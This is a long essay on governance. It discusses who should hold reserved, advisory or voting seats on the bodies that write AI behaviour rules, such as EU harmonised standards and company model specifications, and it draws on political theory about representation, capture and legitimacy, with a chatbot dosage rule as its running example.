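# Seats for Industries, Professions and Affected Groups on the Bodies That Set AI Behaviour Standards

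## The bodies that write rules for AI behaviour, and what a seat on one gives

Legislatures write only part of the rules that govern artificial intelligence. AI companies decide in their own documents how a chatbot should respond to a request for dangerous information. Technical committees work out what a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants must do to meet a legal requirement such as "human oversight". Few applicants have any part in that work. Some proposals would change this with reserved seats, which are places that a body's rules set aside for a named sector, profession or group. A reserved seat may be advisory or carry a vote. Its holder might represent an industry such as banking, a profession such as radiology, or an affected group, meaning people whose lives a rule changes, whether or not they use or sell the technology. Job applicants are an affected group because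 the software ranks them, even though a vendor builds it, an employer buys it, and they may never learn that it exists.

### Companies, committees and advisory bodies

A model specification, which some companies call a constitution, is a document in which an AI company states how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a public target that OpenAI uses to train and evaluate its models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a similar role in training and is the final authority on the character Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Outsiders give feedback on both documents, but the companies decide what goes in. An outsider could hold a seat in such a process only if the company created one or a law required it to.

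Unlike a specification, which covers one company's models, an AI safety standard applies across companies. It is a written technical rule, agreed in a committee, that regulators or customers expect an AI system or its developer to meet. In Europe, a joint committee of two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, does most of this work, and experts join it through their own country's standards body. The committee's first standard in support of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, is EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for the quality management system of any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. Such a system is the set of procedures a firm uses to plan, check and correct its own work, so the standard concerns how the developer works, not any particular answer a model gives.

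A seat on a standards committee gives people outside engineering a say in value judgements, and the treatment of bias is the clearest example. The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, to examine their training data for bias and take steps against it, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, argue that the legislature has in effect outsourced difficult questions of value to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. One test of a hiring tool might require its error rates, both for rejecting qualified candidates and for accepting unqualified ones, to be the same for men and women. Another might require it to select men and women at equal rates. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, no tool that does better than chance can pass both tests, and the committee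 cannot determine by calculation which test is fairer.

Davis and Schmidt also report a dilemma that commentators have raised with the standards organisations. If the organisations settle such questions by themselves, they arguably lack the legitimacy to do so, but if they seek consensus among stakeholders with diverging interests, they may never reach it. Reserved seats would help with legitimacy by including more people in the decision, but would make consensus harder by bringing in more of the disagreement.

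A public authority convenes an advisory body to comment on rules that others write or enforce. The body itself writes no specifications or standards. One example is the EU's AI Act Advisory Forum, whose remit includes standardisation. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, members also discussed AI companions and AI agents in November 2026. Companies' specifications address these subjects too, but no company has to rewrite its specification on the forum's advice.

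### How a harmonised standard acquires legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards organisation writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission first sets out which legal requirements the standard should cover. CEN and CENELEC draft and adopt a text, then the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must treat its system as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. The presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement in question, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*.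 It also begins only after the Commission publishes the reference. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, but that it took effect as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission had published its decision. Companies that followed the standard during those three months had no presumption of conformity from it.

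The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission maintained that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal publishes its reference, and that drafts, minutes and experts' contributions never become part of it. A private committee can therefore write a text with legal force while most of its deliberations remain closed to the public.

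So far this applies to a narrow field. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a guide to the law's timetable, reports that by October 2026 EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models, the class that includes the large language models behind chatbots. For those models, the Commission points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. European standards and company specifications therefore still govern mostly different things, and a seat on the committee would give its holder little say over how a chatbot talks.

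### From comment to veto

The weakest form of participation is commenting. Anyone may comment on a draft harmonised standard during the public enquiry, and OpenAI takes public feedback on its specification. Commenting takes little effort and can expose a fault that insiders missed, but by that stage a text already exists, and the people who wrote it decide what to do with the comments.

The holder of an advisory seat is consulted earlier than the public, and more than once. She sees unpublished papers, hears the reasons behind a proposal and can object before positions are settled. She has no power over the result and perhaps little over the agenda, since under the Act the Advisory Forum prepares its opinions at the request of the Commission or of the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

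A share in drafting goes further, because whoever writes the first version chooses the definitions and decides which options appear, and everyone else has to argue for changes. A drafter without a vote may well shape a standard more than a voter who first sees it in its final form. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. This shows that ANEC took part, which is worth something, but not that it had influence. Showing influence would require knowing which clauses would have been different without ANEC.

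A vote counts directly towards the decision, but often has little effect. On a committee of 21 that decides by simple majority, a single vote changes the outcome only when the other twenty split ten to ten. If eleven members come from one industry and vote together, no other member's vote can change the outcome. Some committees guard against such blocs by sorting members into interest categories, such as producer, user or regulator, and checking that no category is too large. Chamber voting is a stronger safeguard. The committee counts votes separately by category and then combines the results under a fixed rule, so that a majority in one category cannot override the others by numbers alone.

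A veto lets its holder block a decision alone but not replace it with another, so it is most useful to those who are content with the status quo. In the European procedure, the Commission has a veto, although its officials attend the AI standards committee only as observers and neither vote nor help with drafting. The Commission can deny a finished standard its legal effect by declining to publish the reference. Member states and the European Parliament have a weaker power. They may formally object after publication, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

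Consensus can give a determined minority a partial veto, because a participant who will not agree can at least cause delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC work by consensus, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, legislators named the late standards among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than they had expected, and they postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay need not have been deliberate, but when a law's timetable depends on a committee's progress, anyone who can slow the committee has some influence over the law.

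### Whose interests, chosen how, with what power

People arguing about seats tend to conflate three questions: which interests a body represents, how it chooses their representatives, and what power those representatives hold. A promise of "balanced representation" settles at most the first. For example, a proposed "health care" seat on a committee for diagnostic software could go to hospital owners, nurses or patients, who want different things. If it goes to nurses, their union could elect the holder, a minister could appoint one, or the committee could pick a nurse whose views it already likes. That nurse might have a vote or only be invited to comment.

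The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the Advisory Forum's membership to balance commercial against non-commercial interests, and smaller firms against larger ones. The Commission appoints the members from among stakeholders with recognised expertise, and they can only advise. A consumer advocate on the forum may represent consumers' interests well, but consumers did not choose her and cannot remove her. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* describes a separate Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Panel members are chosen for their expertise and not to speak for any interest, so a chemist or an auditor on the panel does not represent chemists or auditors.

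A functional constituency is a set of voters, defined by occupation or sector rather than by where they live, that elects its own members to a legislature or similar body. Corporatism is a system in which the state gives recognised organisations, usually of employers and workers, a formal part in making policy. A citizens' panel is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Citizens' panels appeal to people who distrust organised interests mainly because the members do not represent any organisation.

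### What would count as capture, legitimacy or responsiveness

A regulated industry captures a rule-making body when it consistently steers the body's decisions away from the public interest and towards its own. AI vendors would have captured a standards committee if, by paying for most of its experts' time, they got it to drop tests, year after year, that protect the public and cost vendors money. A count of industry seats does not establish capture. An investigator would need an independent estimate of what the public interest required, a series of decisions that depart from it in the industry's favour, and signs that the industry's actions caused the departure, such as successive drafts in which a vendor's wording replaces a stricter clause for no technical reason. If the committee dropped a stricter test because it did not work, that was not capture, even if vendors welcomed the decision.

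Legitimacy gives people reason to accept a decision they dislike. It may rest on who decided, how they decided or what resulted, which political scientists call input, throughput and output legitimacy respectively. A teacher might accept a rule on automated marking that she thinks mistaken because teachers elected some of the people who made it. A small firm might accept a costly duty to keep records because the committee published its drafts and answered the firm's objections. A patient with no say in a standard for diagnostic software might accept it because misdiagnoses fell. Much of the present dispute over European AI standards is about process. The complaint in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), for example, concerns how openly the work proceeds.

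Evidence of legitimacy has to come from people who dislike the decision, since those who like it would accept it anyway. To test whether it matters who decided, a researcher can present the same unwelcome rule to comparable groups, tell each group that a differently composed body made it, and see whether acceptance changes. To test whether process matters, the researcher can keep the body and the rule the same and vary how openly the body worked. The effect of results is harder to isolate, but it would be good evidence if acceptance rose and fell with a rule's measured performance among people who know nothing about who wrote it. These tests measure whether people accept a decision, not whether they have good reason to, because a body might win acceptance by holding a consultation that it never meant to take into account.

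Responsiveness is the degree to which decisions change when the wishes or needs of the people represented change. If nurses come to want a human check on automated triage, and the relevant standard adds one at its next revision, the committee has probably responded to them. A single moment of agreement proves little, since the committee and the nurses may have agreed all along. Showing responsiveness requires a record of wishes and decisions before and after the change, and some reason to think that the change in wishes caused the change in decisions, since something else, such as a well-publicised accident, might have caused both. OpenAI's statement that public feedback led to many changes in its specification is partial evidence. It indicates that comments can alter the text, but not whose comments did so or how many the company rejected. Responsiveness to one group also does not rule out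 capture, since a committee captured by vendors would follow every shift in their wishes. Wishes and needs can also differ. If patients want a faster diagnosis but need a more accurate one, a committee that gives them speed has responded only to their wishes.

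## The arguments for giving seats to interests, and the objections

People ask chatbots how much of a drug to take, and the chatbot usually cannot tell who is asking. A company's specification or a safety standard might require any of three responses. Under a refusal rule, the model declines to answer and refers the user to a pharmacist. Under a label rule, it repeats the dose and warnings on the package. Under a personal-dose rule, it asks about age, weight, kidney disease and other medicines, then calculates a dose from answers it cannot check.

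Each rule would help some people and harm others. A parent with a feverish child at night is badly served if the AI refuses to answer. Someone who has taken a cold remedy without noticing that it contains paracetamol could damage her liver by also taking the full label dose of paracetamol tablets. A person thinking of suicide could misuse any dose figure the AI gives. Physicians, pharmacists, patients and model developers could each claim a seat on the body that chooses the rule. Four arguments support such claims, though some support only a right to be heard.

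### Those affected should have a say

This argument starts from self-rule, the idea that people should have some control over their own lives. A decision that affects a person's interests takes away part of that control unless she has a share in making it, so everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Political theorists call this the all-affected or affected-interests principle. It reaches further than the more familiar idea that people should have a say in the laws that bind them. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, gives the example of a fishing quota that binds only a country's own fishermen but affects all fishermen. Similarly, a dosage rule binds developers but mostly affects patients, so a body that seated only those it bound would seat only developers.

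Goodin also shows how hard it is to limit the principle. Which people a decision actually affects depends on what the body decides. Refusal affects the parent who needed a quick answer, and the label rule affects the person who takes too much. To seat only the people actually affected, a body would have to decide before it knew who could take part. Goodin therefore counts everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. But who counts then depends on the list of options, and someone chose to consider these three dosage rules and not, say, a duty to verify users' identity. Almost anyone has an interest in something that a body might put on its agenda, so Goodin accepts that, ideally, virtually everyone would have a vote on virtually everything. Since that is impossible, he suggests international law that would compensate people for the effects of decisions made elsewhere. On that approach,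 a patient injured by a wrong dose could claim damages but would not get a seat.

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, and concludes that the principle should therefore not be used to draw boundaries. An ideal without boundaries gives no guidance on where to draw them in practice, and a committee of 21 has to leave out nearly everybody. Defenders have narrowed the claim in response. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* presents it as an account of who is entitled to inclusion, not a theory of how to organise politics. Goodin, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), holds that the principle determines only who should vote on matters that ought to be decided by vote. A separate argument is needed to establish which matters those are. Both replies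 leave open whether anyone should vote on drug dosages at all.

Including too many people may also be a problem. Lagerspetz reports that Goodin disagrees, because people with nothing at stake would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that people with little at stake often vote from prejudice or from a wish to interfere in other people's lives. Even random votes would not cancel out exactly. In Lagerspetz's example, 1,000 affected people vote alongside a million unaffected ones. If the million voted at random, the typical gap between the two sides would be about 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. The affected people would then lose about one time in six, even if they all voted the same way. On a standards committee, the unaffected members might be engineers from firms with no health product, and they may well side with other developers out of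 habit.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They define a stake as the difference a decision makes to how well someone's life goes. Strong feelings do not increase it, and money matters only so far as it affects that person's life. People with no stake would have no formal power, and equal votes would be right where stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in a general election.

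They support the proposal with a theorem. Let I(x) measure how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that gives extra weight to gains for the worse off. In a choice between x and y, the person's vote has weight |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|. If everyone votes according to their interests, the option with the higher total of f(I) across the voters always wins, because the votes for an option add up to its supporters' gains in f(I) and the votes against it add up to its opponents' losses. If f is the square root, for example, a patient whose interests rise from 1 to 4 has a vote of weight 1, while a developer whose interests rise from 100 to 103 has a vote of weight about 0.15.

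Suppose three delegates for developers and one for pharmacists each prefer refusal to the label rule with a stake of 1, and a patients' delegate prefers the label rule with a stake of 5. Refusal wins four to one if votes are equal, but the label rule wins five to four if votes are weighted by stake. The weights must also change from one pair of options to the next. If patients would gain much less from going from label doses to personal doses, their delegate's vote should count for less in that choice.

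Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a body can know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who knew the stakes well enough to set the weights would not need a vote. Lagerspetz raises the more serious objection that weighting by stake assumes people already agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects, how much it affects them and how to balance those interests fairly. These are largely what people argue about in politics. The patients' stake of 5 depends on how often refusal leaves someone without help and how often a figure leads to an overdose. People who disagree about the rule will probably disagree about those frequencies, and so about the weights.

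Weighting could also favour whoever has interests in the most decisions. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting but concede that it would give some rich people more total influence than some poor people. They reply that a large sum of money need not mean a strong interest, and that more control over one's life matters most to those who have little. They reject a rival scheme by Goodin and Tanasoca, which would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. That scheme would probably suit patients better, because a developer with an interest in every clause of a standard would have to spread its votes thinly, while patients could concentrate theirs on the medical clauses.

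A strong claim to a say does not by itself justify a reserved seat, because the principle gives the say to people themselves and a seat goes to their delegate. Lagerspetz holds that representation counts as participation only if the people represented can authorise their representative. A patient advocate whom the committee picked might improve the decision, but she would not give patients self-rule. Brighouse and Fleurbaey allow trustees to hold the share of power that belongs to people who cannot judge their own interests, such as a young child who needs medicine.

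A user who dislikes one company's dosage rule can also try another company's model. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count the ability to leave as a form of power, but they think it can replace a say in the decision only in large, anonymous groups where the decision need not reflect people's interests in detail. Users can't escape an industry-wide standard by switching companies, so the case for giving them a say is stronger there than in one company's specification.

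Lagerspetz concludes that being significantly affected gives a person a right to be heard. This may include rights to be informed and consulted, to complain or appeal, and sometimes to demand reconsideration. Physicians and pharmacists can probably claim no more than this on this argument, since the rule affects their work and income but usually not their health. Patients have more at stake and so a better claim to a vote. Someone would still have to measure their stake and find a delegate whom the patients had chosen. That is difficult when the users are anonymous and, as the economist Mancur Olson argued, large scattered groups seldom organise.

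### Sectors know things that the drafters do not

Pharmacists know that a safe daily total has to count every product containing the drug, and that kidney disease can change how quickly the body clears it. An engineer drafting a dosage rule may not know this, and a rule that overlooks such facts could injure people. This justifies giving pharmacists a voting seat only if their knowledge would not reach the drafters any other way. That assumption is weak, because pharmacists can give evidence, answer written questions or comment on a draft.

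Brighouse and Fleurbaey write that "knowledge does not by itself confer any right to represent others' interests." They argue that experts may properly have more influence than other people when it comes from persuading those who vote with reasons. They allow an exception where everyone wants the same result and members differ only in how well informed they are. In the simplest case, where members judge independently between two options that are equally likely to be right, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of that member's odds of being right. A pharmacist who is right nine times in ten should then have more than five times the weight of an engineer who is right six times in ten.

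That might suit a narrow factual question, such as whether the maximum dose in a draft is correct, but the choice between refusal and the label rule is not purely factual. A pharmacist who knew exactly how many people each rule would harm would still have to weigh one child's untreated fever against a stranger's overdose, and her training gives her no special authority on that. She also has an interest in the answer, since refusal sends customers to her counter.

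Testimony has limits, because a witness answers the questions the committee asks and may never learn that a later draft replaced "maximum daily dose" with "recommended dose". The committee can also ignore her. Developers have facts that nobody else has, such as how often users ask about doses and how often the model gets them wrong, and they may share these more readily as members than as witnesses.

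These are good reasons for experts to see drafts early and often, and for the committee to answer their objections in writing. An advisory seat can provide both. A vote adds nothing to what a pharmacist knows, and it might make her evidence less reliable by tempting her to slant it in her side's favour. A law could require developers to disclose their data whether or not they have a seat. Patients also know things the drafters need to know, such as why they ask a chatbot instead of a pharmacist, but one delegate may know only her own reasons.

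### People comply with rules they helped to write

A rule protects nobody if the people it binds ignore it or follow it only on paper. People who help to write a rule are likely to understand it better, and have had a chance to remove anything unworkable. They may also feel bound by their own agreement. If so, giving seats to those who must apply a rule should make it more effective. Workplace evidence cited by Brighouse and Fleurbaey gives this some support. It indicates that firms are more productive when workers have autonomy and a democratic say, because people are more motivated when they feel they are working for themselves. This may not apply to a competing AI company on a standards committee, whose position is rather different from that of a worker in a firm.

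Negotiated rule-making is a closer parallel. Under its administrator William Ruckelshaus, the US Environmental Protection Agency began negotiating standards with outside interests. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) report in *Tripartism* that these negotiations were generally well received as an improvement on rule-making through litigation, but that critics objected to their "closed shop" features. The negotiating parties may settle their differences by shifting burdens onto people who are not represented.

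High compliance can also mean that a rule requires very little. If developers negotiated a dosage rule that only required the model to add "consult a professional" to every answer, they would all comply and hardly anyone would be safer. A fair test would compare developers who helped write a rule with developers who did not, keeping the rule equally strict for both.

For the dosage rule, the argument mainly favours developers. They are the only claimants the rule binds, and they already have the most influence because they can write their own specifications without a seat. Pharmacists have a smaller claim, because a refusal rule works only if they have time to answer the people the model sends them. Users can also defeat some rules, for instance by claiming to be nurses, but a patients' delegate is unlikely to make millions of anonymous users feel that the rule is their own.

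A vote is also an odd remedy, because the argument relies on developers complying with rules they have agreed to, and a developer that votes against a rule and loses has not agreed to it. Taken strictly, the argument supports a veto for developers, which is much more than advocates of balanced committees usually want. A more modest conclusion is that drafters should consult developers closely about whether a rule can work, and regulators should then enforce it.

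### Public-interest groups can check industry

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that when an agency and a firm deal with each other repeatedly and flexibly, they can learn to cooperate, but the same closeness makes it easier for the firm to capture or corrupt the agency. Governments can rotate officials, limit their discretion or make each agency cover several industries, but these measures make cooperation harder as well as capture. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose empowering public-interest groups as a third party, which they call tripartism. Such a group would have the same information as the agency, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and be able to go to court if the agency failed to act. They also discuss the idea in a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

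Their analysis uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other although both do better if both cooperate. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rule, and the agency can be cooperative or heavy-handed. For example, a side might score 5 for exploiting a cooperative opponent, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if neither does and 0 if the opponent exploits it. In a single round, neither side has a reason to cooperate. Over many rounds, each can cooperate and answer any breach in kind. This is stable if both care enough about the future, which with these scores means valuing the next round more than two-thirds as much as the present one.

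Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight, α, that the agency gives to the firm's payoffs, leaving 1 − α for its own. When the firm evades, the agency gains (1 − α)(1 − 0) + α(1 − 5) = 1 − 5α by retaliating, so once α is above 0.2 it does better to let the evasion pass. But capture also reduces the agency's temptation to exploit a firm that complies in good faith. The gain from doing so is 2 − 5α, which reaches zero only at 0.4. With these payoffs, rising capture removes the agency's incentive to punish evasion before it removes the temptation to exploit. If the payoff from exploiting the other side is 3.5 instead of 5, the order reverses, and at an α of 0.2 the agency would leave honest firms alone and still punish evasion. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore conclude that some forms of capture are desirable.

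When an agency stops punishing firms that cheat, a public-interest group that can act for itself restores the threat of punishment. In *responsive regulation*, a short summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that without some third party, "money power" will capture and corrupt regulation. But an outside group might punish every small lapse and so destroy the cooperation that benefits everyone. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical and call for practical work to discover where it holds, so evidence from actual committees is needed to show whether consumer advocates change outcomes.

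*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical review, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough. A patients' group that depends on grants from an AI company, for example, might be a poor check on that company. One remedy is to let rival groups challenge for its place. Another is to rely on the threat of participation. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations had few resources and in the early 1980s accepted places on only about 50 standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes, so that it could step in if necessary. The standards body had reason to warn the federation about important work, because it would probably find out later and cause political trouble. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Ross Cheit, a scholar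 of safety standards, for the opposite view, that actual participation matters, not the threat of it. The Australian arrangement also depended on outsiders receiving drafts and minutes, which they mostly do not in European AI standardisation.

Industries can also check one another. Ayres and Braithwaite cite examples that Cheit collected from American standards committees. Insurers pressed for strict standards to control their losses, and gas utilities had to consider the employees who would face the victims of accidents. On a dosage committee, a firm that insures developers against injury claims might resist a weak rule as firmly as a patients' group would. Pharmacists might too, although their commercial interest in refusal biases them.

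In 1992 the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers made a broader case for organised groups. They argued that secondary associations, such as unions, employers' federations and consumer groups, can make democracy more equal if public policy helps the right kinds to form and gives them a part in governing. In their view, laws and subsidies affect how broad a group's membership is and how far its leaders answer to its members. A government could, for example, fund a patients' federation on condition that its members elect the leaders. Under the tripartite argument, such a federation is valuable as a check on developers. Cohen and Rogers would also value it as a way for patients to take part in politics.

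Havens Wright Center's *Associations and Democracy* sets out the main dangers of the proposal. Associations given an official role might lose their independence and become instruments of social control. The role might also strengthen an organisation's false claim to be its group's only representative, or encourage each group to pursue its own narrow interest. Elstub describes a similar difficulty in reconciling people's free pursuit of their own aims with the common good. One question in seminar notes from the University of Wisconsin is whether the scheme works only where every side can gain. In the dosage dispute, everyone benefits from a clearer warning, but whether the committee's rule is to refuse or to answer, some patients will be worse off than under the other rule.

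For the dosage rule, tripartism best supports letting a patients' or consumer group see how models behave in tests, question developers and regulators, and complain to a court. For example, if a developer promised that its model never gives personal doses, but tests showed that it gives them to anyone who claims to be a nurse, a group with access to those tests could expose this without having voted on the rule. A vote would add little unless the committee were closely divided. A company's specification poses a further problem because it has no public agency behind it. If the company both writes and enforces the rule, an outside group can watch only the company and has nowhere to appeal unless a law provides a route.

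### The general case against reserved seats

Reserved seats are hard to reconcile with political equality. Suppose a country has 300,000 physicians and 60 million patients, and each group elects one voting member. Each physician then has 200 times as much voting power as each patient. Lagerspetz points to older systems that also gave some people more votes than others, partly because public decisions affected them more. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, voters could have between one and a hundred votes, depending on how much tax they paid. Supporters of weighting by stake can reply that these systems measured stakes badly, because they counted property and ignored almost everything else. But a committee that used a better measure would still have to persuade people that it was better, and a powerful group can usually argue plausibly that its own stake is large.

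The objection has less force outside the state. Lagerspetz observes that hospitals, universities and firms often consult affected groups or give them places on governing bodies without giving every affected person equal power. He thinks the claim to equal power makes sense only within the modern state. A company's specification looks more like an organisation's rules than legislation. A harmonised standard is a harder case because it is part of EU law. In both settings, an advisory seat is easier to reconcile with equality, provided that the final decision-makers do not simply defer to its holder.

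Seats can also entrench today's interests. A body that now reserves places for physicians and pharmacists might leave out the carers or poison-centre staff who later turn out to know most about dosage errors made with chatbots. Existing members would have little reason to admit them, because each new vote dilutes the old ones. Goodin, in Fung and Gray, recalls that middle-class reformers in nineteenth-century Britain were slow to extend the vote to workers once they had it themselves. A regular review of seats would help only if somebody other than the current holders carried it out. Ayres and Braithwaite mention two ways of doing that. Cohen and Rogers would have political parties state in their election platforms which groups should receive official status and on what terms. The political scientist Philippe Schmitter would give every citizen a voucher to assign public funds to an organisation,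 and the state could then recognise the groups that received the most. Both would let the population revise the list, although few voters would be likely to think about drug dosages when doing so.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, questions whether AI decisions need broader and deeper participation. He argues that the call for participation rests on weak grounds, because it does not answer a real demand for legitimacy, and that participation overlaps with existing forms of governance. He also argues that participation uses resources, which leads to injustices, and that it is morally short-sighted in ways that create new problems. He considers it the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the call for it.

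The dosage rule supports some of this. Medicines regulators already approve the dose on a label, and people injured by bad advice can bring claims in court. A committee of delegates that voted on the safe maximum would repeat the regulator's work, probably with less evidence. The overlap is only partial, because approving a label does not settle whether a chatbot should repeat it to a stranger. The Australian federation's limit of about 50 committees supports the point about resources. A large developer could send staff to every meeting on a standard, while a small patients' charity might have to choose between the dosage clause and its ordinary work. Paying delegates would reduce that inequality, but their time would still be limited.

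Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. Here, that might mean a health agency that answers to elected politicians, takes evidence from pharmacists and patients, and publishes reasons for its dosage rule. This alternative is attractive if such an agency has authority over the question. Otherwise the company decides alone, and outside participation may be the only check until a legislature acts. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, challenge the wider scepticism about democratising AI by identifying eight arguments against it that they consider plausible at first sight but mistaken. They acknowledge that people still disagree about what "democratising AI" means and whether it is desirable.

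People can also have power over a decision without sitting on the body that makes it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* recommends strengthening the ability of outsiders to challenge AI companies' decisions. A pharmacist who found that the label doses a model gave were leading to overdoses could demand an answer from the developer, even if her profession had no seat. *Democratising AI* (2023) favours having stakeholders give input and a representative sample of the public decide, which it considers more democratically legitimate than stakeholder participation alone. Pharmacists would explain to the sample how overdoses happen, developers would report how often their models make mistakes, and patients would describe what they do when a chatbot refuses to answer. The sample, most of whom would have been patients at some time, would then choose the rule.

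## Who can speak for an industry, a profession or an affected group

A body that wants to hear from teachers or patients, whether as voters, advisers or witnesses, has to find particular people to speak for them. Suppose a committee is writing a standard for software that marks school essays, and it reserves one seat for teachers. Three people want the seat. The first is a teachers' union official, elected by its members, who last taught twenty years ago. The second marks essays every week, but her colleagues haven't chosen her to speak for them. The third founded a campaign against automated marking. Political theorists disagree about which of them, if any, would represent teachers.

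### Authorisation and accountability

The official can point to an election. In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin divided formal representation into two parts, an account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* treats as the common starting point. Authorisation is how a representative gets her position. Accountability means that the people she represents can punish her if she acts against their wishes. An election provides both, since the members who vote the official in can later vote her out.

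An official could meet both conditions and still do the job badly, so Pitkin also asks whether a representative acts in the interest of the people she represents and responds to them. Voters also cannot judge whether to vote her out unless they can learn what she did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* reports that a code of conduct on the European AI standards committee commits participants not to reveal who else took part or whom they work for. A union official could tell her members what she had argued there, but not which companies had argued against her.

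Union members also have to decide how much freedom to give the official who represents them. Theorists call a representative who follows instructions a delegate, and one who uses her own judgement a trustee. Suppose the union has told the official to insist that a teacher re-mark every essay, and the committee offers re-marking only for essays that fail. A delegate has to refuse or go back for new instructions, which may delay the committee. A trustee can accept, but her members may feel that she conceded what they sent her to defend. Pitkin holds that a representative must be able to act independently, but that her judgement should not seriously and persistently conflict with her constituents' wishes.

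One way to avoid the conflict is to choose someone who already wants what the group wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that where such a person exists, careful selection is more efficient than monitoring and punishing the representative afterwards. The representative would still have to explain their decisions and answer questions about them. When a group relies on selection in this way, who the representative is and what kind of life they have led matter a good deal.

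### Shared experience

A teacher who marks essays every week offers what theorists call descriptive representation, because she resembles the people she would speak for. The resemblance need not be visible. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that a legislator with a farming background is to that degree a descriptive representative of farmers.

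Mansbridge gives "a contingent yes" to descriptive representation, in which members of a group represent it. She thinks it has real costs, and that disadvantaged groups have most reason to want it in four situations. The first is when they distrust outsiders too much to speak frankly to them. The second is when their interests are "uncrystallised", meaning an issue is so new that candidates and parties have not taken positions on it. The third is when other people have long treated them as unfit to rule, and the fourth is when past discrimination has left them with little reason to accept the institution's authority.

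Mansbridge illustrates uncrystallised interests with the example of Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the US Senate in 1993. Another senator's amendment to a bill would have renewed the design patent for an emblem featuring the Confederate flag. Moseley-Braun had almost certainly never mentioned the subject in her campaign, so her voters could not have instructed her on it. She noticed the amendment, objected, and persuaded enough senators to change their votes. Many interests in AI are also uncrystallised. A teachers' union might settle its policy on automated marking before the software starts writing feedback in the teacher's name. The union's official would then have no instructions on that feedback, but a working teacher might see the problem at once.

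Mansbridge's argument gives industries little support, because she makes it for groups that some process has kept out. She suggests asking whether dominant groups ever deliberately made it hard for such a group to represent itself, and a maker of marking software would struggle to show that this had happened to it.

Shared experience also matters more when members are trying to understand a problem than when they are settling a conflict of interests by voting. Mansbridge calls the first task deliberation and the second aggregation. Left-handed people, for example, should have a voice in deliberation about the design of surgical instruments, because right-handed people may overlook something. In a vote, a right-handed member can represent left-handers perfectly well if she will lose her place for ignoring their interests. Aggregation requires that each side have votes in proportion to its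 numbers, but the members who cast them need not resemble the people they represent.

Mansbridge thinks a disadvantaged group usually needs several representatives, although in theory deliberation needs only one person for each relevant perspective. Several representatives can work out new ideas together, may be more willing to voice an unpopular view, and can cover the subcommittees where much of the detail is decided. Most importantly, they can disagree with one another. A primary-school teacher and a teacher of examination classes may want quite different things from marking software, and a committee that hears only one of them will probably assume that other teachers share her view.

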